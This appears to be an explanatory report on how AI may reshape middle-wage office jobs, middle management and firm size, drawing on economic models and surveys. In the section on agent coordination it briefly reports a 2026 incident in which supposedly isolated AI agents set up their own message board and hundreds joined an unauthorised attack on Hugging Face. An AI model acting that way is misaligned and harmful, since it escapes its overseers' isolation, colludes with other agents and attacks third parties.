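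*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that advertised work has moved away from tasks that language models can do, mainly because employers advertised fewer jobs in occupations with many of these tasks. Within the occupations that remained, the share of these tasks stayed about the same. This doesn't rule out merged roles, because a job can gain tasks without changing that share. The paper appears to use the ShanghaiTech project's data, extended to June 2026, and Qin Chen was that project's chief data scientist.

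Changes in job content played a larger part in the American advertisements. In both countries, though, existing employees may have taken on extra tasks long before employers rewrote their advertisements.

### When a merger reduces employment

In the insurance example, merging the roles removes the half-hour hand-off, so the insurer needs fewer hours for each claim. Suppose that each month it handles 1,000 claims and each employee works 155 hours. The table shows how many full-time workers it needs.

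| | Collecting documents | Assessment and letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 7.1 | 12.9 | 20.0 |
| With AI, separate jobs | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.2 |
| With AI, merged jobs | 7.1 | 3.9 | 11.0 |
| With AI, merged jobs, 82% more claims | 12.9 | 7.1 | 20.0 |

AI's work on the letters removes almost six of the 20 jobs, and the merger removes about three more. Labour costs per claim fall by a third, but the insurer would need 82% more claims to employ as many people as before. Lower prices alone are unlikely to generate that many, because handling claims is only part of the cost of insurance and cheaper paperwork doesn't cause more accidents.

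Demand is more likely to absorb the saving where customers have useful projects that they can't yet afford. Suppose three software specialists finish ten features a month, and three people in merged roles can finish 20. A firm that wants only ten features then needs half as many people, but a firm with a long list of features that customers would pay for can keep all three and build twice as much. The longer hours on AI-related Upwork contracts are consistent with clients attempting more work, though they don't show that merging tasks was the reason. Garicano and colleagues find that removing tasks from a weak bundle displaces workers once demand for the product responds too little to its price.

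Firms can merge roles without dismissing anyone. For example, the assessor might take over the AI-drafted letters when the letter-writer retires. This fits the report by SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, that personnel executives see role consolidation more than layoffs. Even if growth brings total employment back to 20, the merged job requires the skill to assess claims, so a clerk who could have applied to write letters would need further training to get it.

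## Is AI reducing the number of middle managers?

There is no good evidence yet that AI has reduced the number of middle managers across the economy. Some large companies have removed managers and given the rest bigger teams, citing AI as one reason, but the average American manager's team was already growing before generative AI.

Middle managers pass information up and down, solve problems that their staff can't, check that work gets done and train people. AI is better suited to some of these tasks than others. In *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026), the head of a training company says that a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to keep people in sync, and that software can now do that work. The decision to give a struggling employee another chance is harder to hand over to software.

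Most managers also do some of the same work as their teams. Harter's *Span of Control* describes an American study by the polling firm Gallup in which 97% of managers did such work, spending a median of 40% of their time on it. A firm that removes a manager therefore has to find someone else to do that work.

### Why firms have hierarchies

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, explains hierarchy as a way to reserve experts' time for the problems that need it. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rarer ones to specialists. For example, most of an insurer's claims handlers would rarely use training in disputed fire claims, so it is cheaper to train one manager they can ask than to train them all.

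Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version of this model in which the number of workers one manager can support is

*n* = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*)).

Here *z* is the share of problems that workers solve alone, and *h* is the time a manager spends on each request for help, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one problem. If workers solve half their problems alone and *h* is 0.4, a manager can support five people. If AI handles half of the requests that used to reach the manager, *z* rises to 0.75 and the manager can support ten. The same is true if AI instead halves the time the manager spends on each request.

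Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that can do the work themselves. If the agents can solve about the same problems as an ordinary worker, they take over routine work, and the best human problem solvers switch to helping the agents. Some former workers become problem solvers for the people who still do routine work. If the agents can solve the same problems as existing problem solvers, the least knowledgeable workers ask AI for help instead of people, and the weakest human problem solvers go back to routine work. The effect on manager-like jobs can therefore reverse as AI improves.

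The main version of the model has at most two layers, so nobody in it is strictly a middle manager. It also has no unemployment, so a displaced problem solver always finds other work.

### From team size to the number of managers

A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them. A modest change in spans has a large effect on the number of managers because managers also report to managers. The table shows this for a firm with 1,000 front-line staff, counting each part-filled team as a whole team.

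| | Span of five | Span of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Managers of front-line staff | 200 | 100 |
| Second level | 40 | 10 |
| Third level | 8 | 1 |
| Fourth level | 2 | – |
| Fifth level | 1 | – |
| All managers | 251 | 111 |

Dividing the number of front-line staff by the span minus one gives nearly the same totals, 250 and 111. Doubling the span removes more than half of the managers and two of the five layers. The largest percentage cut is among people who manage other managers, whose number falls from 51 to 11.

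### How far can spans widen?

If AI made coordination almost free, the formula would let one person manage thousands. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, argues that some decisions will still need a person, such as an editor's choice to run a contested story. In this model, each team member takes up a share of the manager's time equal to

*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) / (1 + γ*K*).

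Here *c*₀ is the share before AI, *f* is the part that AI can't reduce, *K* is the firm's AI capability, and γ is how well that capability saves time. The largest possible span is 1/*c*, which approaches 1/*f* as AI improves.

Suppose each team member takes up 20% of a manager's time, so a manager can supervise up to five people. The next table compares a firm where 5% always needs a person with one where AI could eventually do all the supervising.

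| Share of reducible time that AI saves | Span if 5% needs a person | Managers per 1,000 staff | Span if nothing does | Managers per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 250 | 5 | 250 |
| Half | 8 | 143 | 10 | 111 |
| 90% | 15 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| All | 20 | 53 | No limit | Close to none |

The remaining human decisions keep managers from disappearing, but they still allow the firm to cut almost four fifths of them.

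Farach assumes rather than measures the size of this remainder, and also assumes that it grows in proportion to the team. If a manager's unavoidable decisions took the same time for a team of five as for a team of 50, they wouldn't by themselves limit the size of the team. As motivation, Farach cites a benchmark in which AI models got 62% of decisions right when the evidence was already available, but 21% when it would emerge only from substantial later work. Training improved the models' scores, so the benchmark doesn't show that the limit is permanent.

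AI's mistakes could even narrow spans at first. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models AI whose confident errors people have to find and correct. For example, a firm might have 100 workers and ten experts. If AI takes over the work of 30 workers but the experts get as many difficult cases as before, the number of workers per expert falls from ten to seven. Later, when better AI and more skilled workers send fewer cases to the experts, the firm might need only five experts for 60 workers, or twelve per expert. Xu and colleagues warn that firms that remove layers too early may have too few experts to check work and handle exceptions.

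In this example, the number of workers per manager falls because there are fewer workers, not more managers. Researchers who looked only at this ratio could therefore miss a fall in management jobs if junior hiring fell too.

Neither model explains why AI would threaten the middle of a hierarchy more than the top or bottom. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, find that the pressure to replace people can peak at intermediate levels, depending on how the savings and the feasibility of replacement change with rank. Suppose an hour of work costs $30 on the front line, $80 in middle management and $300 at the top, and AI can do 60%, 40% and 5% of the work at those levels, respectively. Before the cost of the AI, the possible savings are $18, $32 and $15 an hour, so using AI saves the most in middle management. If AI can do only 20% of middle managers'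 work, the saving there falls to $16 an hour, and using AI saves the most on the front line.

The result requires a single-crossing condition, meaning roughly that the balance between savings and feasibility shifts direction only once as rank rises. Banerjee and colleagues also assume that AI's coordination costs rise no faster with rank than people's do. They find that AI can reduce the number of layers only if the firm can remove a layer without raising its costs, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Their model also omits how managers acquire knowledge and how difficult problems reach them, which is the main reason firms have managers in Garicano's theory.

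### Flattening before generative AI

Large American companies were already removing layers of management in the 1980s and 1990s. *The Flattening Firm* (Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf, 2006) used data on about 300 of them from 1986 to 1999 and found that more managers came to report directly to the chief executive, with fewer levels between the chief executive and division heads. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) points out that these data cover only the top of each company.

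Digital technology has not always made firms flatter. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* summarises a 2014 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in which information tools and communication tools had opposite effects. Workers had more autonomy and plant managers had wider spans of control where firms used information tools, such as planning and design software, but workers had less autonomy where firms used communication tools, such as intranets. The explanation is that information tools help people find answers themselves, while communication tools make it easier to ask the boss. AI can serve both functions, answering employees' questions and giving senior managers a summary of what every team is doing.

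The same paper studied software for shared planning and task tracking at 3,017 American public companies from 2010 to 2019. After a firm adopted it, managers' share of employees fell by about 3%, for example from 10% to 9.7%. This software reduces the need for supervision, as AI might, but its effect on managers' share of employees was small.

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* that firms that invested in earlier kinds of AI also became flatter, with a larger share of junior workers and smaller shares of middle managers and senior staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger found nearly the reverse at firms that adopted generative AI. Many of the senior workers in their study manage nobody, but the contrast suggests that the effects of earlier AI may be a poor guide to what happens next.

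Ewens and Giroud measured whole hierarchies at more than 3,100 American public companies from 2016 to 2023. They inferred each firm's layers from job moves in online résumés, treating most moves within a firm as promotions. The average firm had about ten layers, and hierarchies became flatter over time. A ten-percentage-point rise in AI's share of a firm's job advertisements was associated with about 6% fewer layers, or a little over half a layer at the average firm. The estimates are significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and don't establish that AI was the cause. The data end about a year after ChatGPT's release.

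Factors other than AI also affect hierarchies. Ewens and Giroud found that drug companies added about 4% more layers after the pandemic began, when they faced a surge in demand and a new scientific problem. In another version of the study, firms facing greater competitive threats had flatter hierarchies.

### What has happened to managers since 2022?

Vacancies, layoffs and employment can differ widely as measures of the same change. A firm with 100 middle managers might lose ten each year. If it advertises only five replacements, its vacancies for managers fall by half and its employment of managers falls by 5%, with no layoffs. If it fills those five posts by promoting its own staff instead, it advertises no manager vacancies, but employment of managers still falls by 5%. Comparisons also depend on the starting date. Vacancies in occupations exposed to AI peaked in spring 2022, so a decline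 measured from that peak includes the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

Data on team size suggest that the average team is growing while the typical team has stayed about the same size. Gallup's surveys found that the average American manager led 10.9 people in 2024 and 12.1 in 2025, while the median stayed at five or six. Harter attributes much of the rise to a two-percentage-point increase in the share of teams with at least 25 people. If two managers in every 100 went from leading six people to leading 66, the average would rise by 1.2 and the median would not change. About two thirds of managers still lead fewer than ten people.

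The trend is also older than generative AI. Gallup reports that average team size has grown by nearly 50% since 2013, which implies an average of about eight in 2013. Roughly 70% of the increase had therefore happened by 2024. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *The megamanager era* that the average has nearly doubled and credits the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but the figures are Gallup's and the increase is smaller.

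Small firms have changed more. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* reports that 8,500 small businesses using the payroll company Gusto had nearly six workers for each manager, up from just over three in 2019. Restaurants and other service businesses changed first, because wages rose sharply after the pandemic and borrowing became more expensive. Many did not replace managers who left. This is good evidence that managers now supervise more workers, but weak evidence about the effect of AI. Many small firms also have no middle layer to remove.

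The consultancy Korn Ferry surveyed 15,000 professionals worldwide, and 41% of employees said their companies had cut management layers in the previous year. Goldman cites this figure as a sign of flattening. It is a share of employees, not companies, so one large employer can account for many of the answers. It also doesn't show how many managers lost their jobs or whether AI contributed to the cuts.

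Official statistics can't settle the question because they classify managers by function, such as finance or marketing, not by rank. Harter cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics ratio of one manager for every 11.5 employees, which is close to Gallup's average but doesn't separate middle managers from others. The share of American jobs in high-paid occupations, a group that includes management, business, finance and healthcare, has risen slightly since 2022. Middle management could have shrunk within that group, but there is no sign of a collapse.

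The clearest cuts are at technology companies. Axios reports that Google cut its manager and vice-president roles by 10%, and that Microsoft and Amazon have also set out to reduce management. It says these companies seem to be cutting costs while they spend heavily on AI, and that it isn't clear AI is doing the managers' work. In 2026 the internet company Cloudflare cut about 20% of its workforce despite record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said most of those who left were "measurers", a group that he said included finance, legal and audit staff as well as middle managers. Goldman concludes that flattening is still far from mainstream and that the largest changes are at companies with advanced technology.

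### Did Gartner's forecast come true?

In 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2026 one in five organisations would use AI to flatten their structures and eliminate more than half of their middle management jobs. Lichtenberg describes this as a prediction that one in five businesses would plan to use AI to streamline layers, which is a much weaker claim.

The forecast was almost certainly too high, at least for the United States. In the Census survey, only 18% of firms were using AI by January 2026, and 2% reported reducing staff. Most surveyed firms are small, and large firms have more middle managers to cut. But even when larger employers are given more weight, only 32% used AI. For the forecast to be right, nearly two thirds of those users would have had to halve their middle management.

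The rise in the average number of people reporting to each manager doesn't show that AI is reducing the number of middle managers. If a fifth of organisations of average size lost half their middle managers, about 10% of these jobs would disappear and the average would rise by about 11%, which matches the increase in Gallup's average between 2024 and 2025. But Gallup's figure covers managers of all kinds, depends heavily on a few very large teams and doesn't show what caused the increase.

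The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 775 leaders around the world, and 38% expected AI adoption to lead to fewer middle managers (Tilo, 2026, *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?*). Another 36% expected fewer front-line managers and project leaders, but only 4% expected cuts among top executives. The leaders surveyed may see other people's jobs as easier to automate than their own.

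### What larger teams cost

A manager of a very large team may not have time to develop anyone. Harter recommends a weekly conversation of 15 to 30 minutes with each employee. At 30 minutes each, this takes six hours a week for a team of 12 and 25 hours for a team of 50, the number of employees per manager that Lichtenberg reports for a new AI engineering division at Meta. A manager who works 40 hours a week and spends 40% of them on other work has 24 hours left, enough for 48 employees. If these conversations have to be with a person, they are an example of Farach's limit, so the team can't grow beyond 48 even if AI does the rest of the work of managing it.

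In Gallup's data, managers who spend more than 40% of their time on their own work are less engaged, meaning less committed to and enthusiastic about their jobs, and the problem gets worse as their teams grow. Gallup reports that engagement among managers worldwide has fallen by nine percentage points since 2022, to 22%. Larger teams may have contributed, but so could many other changes at work. Gallup sells tools for choosing and training managers, so it has an interest in concluding that managers matter.

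Gusto found higher productivity in industries with more managers. Ewens and Giroud found that companies with more layers had higher profits and less volatile share prices than others of similar size in the same industry, although they also had higher overheads and less revenue per employee. Both findings are correlations, and successful companies may be able to afford more managers. Still, they are evidence against the idea that management layers are mostly waste. Companies with more layers also promoted more of their own staff, so removing layers could make it harder for the remaining employees to advance.

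Demand for experienced people has held up better than demand for beginners, which fits Xu and colleagues' prediction for the early stages of AI adoption. Some of the experienced people are managers, but ADP's payroll data don't show how many. Managers' work may also be changing in a way that isn't visible in counts of managers. Goldman reports that firms increasingly expect managers to direct AI agents and check the agents' work. Spans of control include only the people who report to a manager, so a manager in charge of three employees and twenty agents has a span of three.

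## Why might AI make firms fewer and larger, or smaller and more numerous?

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market takes time and money. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree a price, and write and enforce a contract. A firm avoids some of this by directing its own employees. But coordinating work inside a firm also has a cost, which tends to rise as the firm grows. A firm therefore expands until doing one more thing itself costs as much as buying it from outside.

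AI can lower both costs, so theory alone doesn't settle whether firms will get larger or smaller. Much depends on how well AI agents work together and whether AI makes it cheaper for one firm to be good at many things. The theory is about firms, but its implications differ across middle-wage office jobs, middle management and mid-career posts.

### Make or buy

Suppose an insurer can investigate suspicious claims with its own staff or hire a specialist firm. The specialist does the work more cheaply because it does nothing else, but the insurer has to negotiate the fee, explain each case and check the result.

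| Cost per investigation | Own staff | Specialist firm |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 + $30 to coordinate = $130 | $85 + $50 to contract = $135 |
| AI halves coordination and contracting costs | $115 | $110 |
| AI halves coordination costs but cuts contracting costs by only a fifth | $115 | $125 |

Before AI, the insurer uses its own staff. If AI halves both kinds of cost, the insurer switches to the specialist, because the remaining contracting costs no longer outweigh the specialist's lower price. If AI cuts costs more inside the firm than outside it, the insurer keeps the work in-house.

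### What could make firms larger

Some costs of adopting AI hardly depend on a firm's size. If connecting AI to a firm's records and making it secure costs $2 million, that is $20,000 per employee at a firm of 100 people and $200 at a firm of 10,000.

Large firms also have more data of their own. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a feedback loop in which agents produce records as they work, and the firm uses those records to improve the agents. An insurer with a million claims a year would learn faster than one with a thousand. The gains from data usually diminish as firms collect more, but Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may keep improving for longer.

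AI labour is also easy to copy. A firm that trains an excellent claims handler gains only one, and may lose that person to a rival. If it improves an AI agent instead, it can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing, so a shortage of skilled staff no longer limits its growth.

Finally, AI agents may be easier to coordinate than people. Copies of one AI model can pass on all their working files and don't compete for promotion, whereas people explain things slowly, leave out details and have their own careers to consider. However, Hadfield and Koh also note that developers can't be sure what goals their agents have learned, so firms may have to spend some of their savings on supervising the agents.

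### What could keep firms small

AI lets a small firm rent expertise that once required a whole department. Five people with a good AI system might draft contracts, analyse sales and answer customers in several languages. If the AI is sold as a finished product, the supplier pays most of the development costs and spreads them across all its customers. This weakens the advantage large firms get from spreading fixed costs over more output.

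Starting a firm also costs less when AI writes much of the software. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) cites WhatsApp, which had about 55 employees and more than 450 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014. WhatsApp served a huge market with a small workforce long before generative AI, and AI could make this possible in more industries.

AI can make contracting easier too, by comparing suppliers, writing specifications and checking the work. Shared technical standards would help further by reducing the number of connections firms have to maintain. Connecting 20 suppliers' systems directly to one another takes 190 connections, compared with 20 if each system connects through one standard.

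### Competence and coordination

In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg, all at Google DeepMind, model how AI could change the size of firms. They present their results as consequences of the model's assumptions, not as forecasts.

They separate two abilities. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, and it raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination is the ability to build on colleagues' work, and it determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. In their main example, output per worker in a firm with *m* members is

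*L* × e^(φ*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1).

Here *L* is the firm's competence, *y* is its members' average coordination, and φ sets how much the firm gains by dividing up the work. The second term rises as the firm grows, because members can specialise, but it soon levels off. If *y* is below 1, the third term falls, because each member has more colleagues to keep up with. Output per worker is highest at the firm's best size,

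*m*\* = φ / (1 − *y*) − 1.

Competence doesn't appear in this formula. If every member of the firm became twice as good at coding and writing, the firm would produce twice as much but its best size would stay the same. Coordination has a large effect on the best size, as the table shows for φ = 1.75, the value Imas and colleagues use.

| Average coordination (*y*) | Best size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
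| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| Above 1 | No limit |

These sizes count people and AI agents together. Nobody has measured *y* or φ for real firms, so the pattern matters more than the numbers. Early improvements in coordination add a few members, while an equal improvement when coordination is already close to 1 can add hundreds.

The model also shows why AI can outperform most individuals on tests and still do worse than human firms. Suppose coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the reverse scores. Imas and colleagues combine the scores using the harmonic mean, which penalises weaknesses, so a coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each task, so its competence is 5. An AI that scores 4 at both tasks has a competence of 4, which is more than twice that of either worker alone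 but lower than the team's.

The next worker added is a coordinator, who scores only 1 at each task and would rank last on a test of individual skill, but scores 0.97 for coordination, compared with 0.75 for the specialists. The coordinator would earn 0.70 in the model's units working alone, but earns 2.41 in a firm with six specialists because the whole team becomes more productive.

### Why firms might shrink and then become very large

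Firms may shrink at first if AI is good at tasks but bad at teamwork. Suppose people have a coordination score of 0.75, AI agents have a score of 0.55, and the best size for the members of an all-human firm is six. If the firm moves to an equal mix of people and agents, its average coordination score falls to 0.65 and its best size falls to two people and two agents. If the agents are skilled enough, those four can produce more than the original six did.

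If AI becomes better than people at coordination, it favors larger firms instead. Replacing a person with an agent then raises the firm's average coordination ability and makes a larger firm worthwhile. Coordination matters more in a larger firm, so growth gives the firm a further reason to use agents.

When the AI coordination score is above 1, output per agent keeps rising as a firm grows. At a score of 1.25, for example, a very large firm could produce ten times as much with about 6.3 times as many agents. One AI firm can therefore undercut all the others, and in a very large market it ends up with almost all the sales. If its agents improve further, it may need fewer of them, because demand is limited. When the score is below 1, an expanding market makes room for more firms of limited size.

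Imas and colleagues don't expect a single firm to literally take over. They note that regulation, competition among AI suppliers, limited capacity and fixed supply contracts would probably prevent it. Demand also limits firm size in smaller markets, where human firms can survive even in the model.

### Gradual and sudden job losses

Employment can fall gradually when people and AI work in the same firms, because each improvement in AI makes it worthwhile to replace a few more people. In one of Imas and colleagues' examples, the number of specialists in a mixed firm falls steadily from 4.58 to zero as AI's score at both tasks rises from 3 to about 3.3. (The model allows fractions of a worker.)

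The fall can be sudden when human firms compete with firms that use only AI. In another example, twelve specialists work in human firms, and a person and an AI agent each cost 1. The human teams produce 13.8 units per worker. The AI scores 4 at both tasks, and only its coordination improves. The model's formulas give these results:

| AI coordination | Best size of an AI firm | Output per agent | Cheaper producer |
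|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.8 | 12.2 | Human firms |
| 0.85 | 10.7 | 13.7 | Human firms, barely |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 15.6 | AI firms |

Just above 0.85, the AI firms become cheaper and all twelve people lose their jobs at once. The AI is no better at coding or writing than before, so a benchmark of those skills would not predict the losses. The AI firms have only about 11 agents each at this point, so sudden job losses don't require a giant firm.

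The drop is sharp partly because the human firms in the example are identical, so they all fail at once. Real firms differ in their costs, customers and contracts, which would spread the losses over time.

Whether people and AI work in the same firms depends on their relative strengths. If people are better at some tasks and AI at others, mixed firms do well and jobs tend to disappear gradually. If one is better at both the tasks and coordination, separate firms may do better, and job losses can be sudden. An economy could also lose jobs gradually and then suddenly as AI coordination improves.

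### A few firms everywhere, or many specialists?

Imas and colleagues mostly ask how large a firm can get within one market, while Hadfield and Koh also consider how many industries one firm might enter. Hadfield and Koh draw on a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, in which firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to separate them. If AI reduces the cost of keeping different capabilities in one firm, and different industries start to need similar capabilities, the economy can switch suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate in many industries. For example, an AI system that assesses insurance claims might need little extra training to assess loan applications, so an insurer could expand into lending.

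Measures of industry concentration could miss this kind of consolidation. Suppose ten industries each have ten equal-sized specialist firms, 100 firms in all. If ten large firms replace them and each takes 10% of every industry, the number of firms falls by 90%, but the HHI in each industry stays at 1,000. Hadfield and Koh point out that large firms don't necessarily have market power. In this example, each industry still has ten competitors.

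Klein and Wieczorek expect AI to break up firms in fast-changing fields such as law, medicine and software. In their "headless firm", a customer describes a goal to an AI interface, which uses shared technical standards to pass the work to competing specialist agents. These agents can come from different companies, so the firm that deals with the customer can be very small. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for such systems, so they have a financial interest in this idea.

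The two accounts differ mainly in what they assume about the cost of staying good at many things. Klein and Wieczorek assume that when fields change fast, this cost rises faster than the number of fields a firm covers, because a change in one system affects others. Hadfield and Koh consider the case in which AI lowers the cost, because skills learned in one field carry over to others. If keeping up with one field costs $1 million a year, ten specialist firms spend $10 million between them. One firm covering all ten fields might spend $15 million under Klein and Wieczorek's assumption, which favours the specialists, or $6 million in Hadfield and Koh's case, which favours the large firm.

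Klein and Wieczorek also argue that a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up across hundreds of clients. But a large firm can spread the same cost across its own branches and customers, so this argument favours specialists only when no single firm does enough of the work itself.

Klein and Wieczorek expect AI to help large firms grow in slower-changing fields such as logistics and manufacturing, even though they expect firms to shrink elsewhere. They also predict that a few very large companies will run the shared systems that connect specialists, while medium-sized firms lose ground. If those companies control who gets work and at what price, they could hold much of the power even though there are more firms.

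Specialists are also harder to combine when their work has to fit together exactly. If each supplier's work has to be checked against every other's, four suppliers need six checks and twelve need 66. Klein and Wieczorek therefore don't apply their prediction to work such as settling bank payments. They have not tested the theory against data on firm sizes, and their early evidence from companies using AI agents is anecdotal.

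### Do AI agents coordinate better than people?

Imas and colleagues propose measuring how output grows as a firm adds identical AI agents, each with the same amount of computing. If doubling the number of agents more than doubles output at large scale, AI has passed the threshold at which firm size has no limit. AI could coordinate better than people without passing that threshold, but showing this would require giving the same projects to human teams of different sizes. The parts of each project would also have to depend on one another, because agents answering separate questions have nothing to coordinate.

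AI has scored below the threshold in tests so far. In *Import AI 475*, Clark (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's finding that using ten times as many agents is worth about as much as letting one agent process three to five times as much text. Imas and colleagues cite Ord's estimates as equivalent to a coordination score of 0.48 to 0.68. At those values, doubling the number of agents multiplies output by about 1.4 to 1.6. Clark notes that human teams have similarly diminishing returns, so the estimates don't show that agents coordinate better than people.

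Groups of agents do save time. In Ord's analysis, four agents processed about twice as much text as one agent to reach the same result, but could in theory finish in half the time. A firm racing a competitor might pay for that speed, and Imas and colleagues accept that the estimates leave out this benefit.

Several experiments show a pattern similar to the model's best size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that efficiency per agent rises as a group grows, then falls because of coordination overhead. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), researchers divided 100 copies of a fairly small AI model into teams of equal size. The best team size was between one agent and all 100, which is closer to an industry of several firms than to a monopoly.

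More capable agents may even benefit less from working in groups. *PACE* (2026) summarises a study by Kim and colleagues of 260 ways to set up AI agents. When a single agent got more than about 45% of answers right, adding agents that communicated made the results worse. *PACE* also cautions that such thresholds are hard to establish, partly because a group can use more computing than the single agent it is compared with. If the finding holds, agents could become more competent for years without large groups of them becoming worthwhile.

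The limit also depends on how people organize the agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports that, with a new method, accuracy on a difficult research test rose from 38.1% with one agent to 65.3% with sixteen. With an older method, in which every agent received the others' output, increasing the number of agents from two to sixteen meant processing almost nine times as much text, while accuracy stayed at around 30%. Better methods could therefore improve coordination without a better underlying model. On a software test, however, adding agents beyond eight did not help even with the new method.

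Agents may also learn to organise themselves. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026), who teaches managers, says he had expected people to design how groups of agents work, much as they design companies. He now thinks AI can learn to organise work. This is one expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but it bears directly on whether firms will need people to coordinate work.

The largest groups of AI agents still relied on people for some of their coordination. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), OpenAI used a group of about ten thousand agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Researchers decided which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and passed ideas from one group to another. They didn't try the problem with a single agent, so the result doesn't show how much the group's size contributed.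 In tests of teams of one to 100 Claude Opus 5.5 agents on 24-hour tasks, scores rose with team size but with diminishing returns.

Firms also need agents to coordinate on the right goal. Imas and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, set up their own message board during a security test. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents organised a large joint effort, but it wasn't their assigned work. A firm that can't prevent this may have to keep its groups of agents small, even if the agents communicate well.

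### What each outcome could mean for middle-tier jobs

None of these models ranks occupations by pay or follows people through their careers, so applying them to middle-tier jobs requires further assumptions.

If firms break up into small specialists, middle management could shrink even if the number of front-line teams stays the same. In a firm with 1,000 front-line staff where each manager supervises ten people, 110 of the 111 managers report to another manager. If 100 independent firms with ten front-line staff each did the same work, 100 people would still lead teams, but each would head a firm, so none would be a middle manager.

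The effect on middle-wage office jobs would depend on who does the small firms' administration. Breaking up a large firm could create clerical jobs if each small firm hires a bookkeeper, but it would eliminate such jobs if the firms all use the same AI accounting service. Mid-career workers might find more openings, since a firm of ten can't easily spare someone to train beginners, but fewer people would then be trained to fill those posts later. Klein and Wieczorek expect highly skilled people in small firms to earn more and people in easily replaced roles to earn less, provided AI suppliers don't take most of the gains.

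If firms merge instead, middle-wage office jobs are at risk because the merged firm doesn't need two payroll departments. The effect on middle management depends on why the firms merged. A firm that grows because it has better data may still need a manager for every ten people, and more layers above them. But if it grows because AI has become good at coordination, it would need fewer managers, since AI would do much of their work.

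In Imas and colleagues' model, coordinators are the closest equivalent to middle managers. When AI becomes better than every person at coding and writing but not at coordination, coordinators earn more than specialists (0.48 compared with 0.39). But both earn less than before AI, when coordinators earned 2.41 and specialists 4.15. When AI coordination passes the threshold instead, some coordinators lose their jobs, while all the specialists keep theirs in the smaller market. So if managers are in demand today because AI agents coordinate badly, that demand may not last.

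Pay could also fall further than the loss of firms that still hire people would suggest. In the model, these firms can keep wages above what their workers could earn elsewhere, even when they produce only a tiny share of the industry's output. If AI firms undercut the last of them, wages drop to that lower level.

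## Are industries concentrating as AI spreads, and does that cost middle-tier jobs?

American industries became more concentrated as computers spread, and in the 2010s concentration rose most where firms invested most in AI. Since 2019 the link with AI has almost disappeared, at least among listed companies. There is no direct evidence yet that AI-driven consolidation has reduced middle-tier employment, although research on earlier mergers suggests routine office work is at risk. "Middle-tier" here mostly means middle-wage office jobs, because studies of concentration rarely identify middle managers or mid-career workers.

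### Superstar firms

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) uses US census data on firms in six broad sectors, mostly from 1982 to 2012. In the average industry, the four largest and twenty largest firms increased their share of sales, while their share of employment grew less. Companies that employ over 5,000 people accounted for 28% of American jobs in 1987, and by 2016 they accounted for 34%.

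The study tries to explain why wages make up a smaller share of income than they used to. The most productive firms in an industry, the "superstars", pay a smaller share of their value added in wages, partly because they charge higher prices relative to their costs. If they win customers from other firms, labour's share of the industry's income falls even if it stays the same at every firm. Suppose wages are 40% of value added at the superstar and 70% at its rivals. If the superstar grows from 30% of the industry to 50%, labour's share falls from 61% to 55%.

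Most of the fall in labour's share came from shifts between firms, and the fall was largest in industries where sales became most concentrated. In manufacturing, when the top four firms' share of sales rose by ten percentage points over five years, payroll's share of value added typically fell by about 1.5 points. But the top four's share rose by only about one point every five years, while payroll's share fell by about two, so that relationship alone accounts for less than a tenth of the fall. Much of the shift between firms must have happened without changing the top four's combined share.

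Labour's share can fall without job losses. In the example, total wages stay the same if the industry's value added grows by about 11%. Autor and colleagues found no clear link between concentration and labour's share when they measured concentration by employment instead of sales.

Large firms also became more specialised. The biggest firm in the average industry operated in 13 other industries in 1982 and in fewer than nine by 2012. Amazon, which sells in many industries, was an exception. At least until 2012, the trend was the opposite of what Hadfield and Koh suggest could happen with AI, where a few firms spread across the economy.

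### How much did computers contribute?

Computers can't have started the trend toward concentration. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2022) found that the top 1% of American corporations had been gaining share for a century. The rise was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. Computers could still have helped it spread to the second group.

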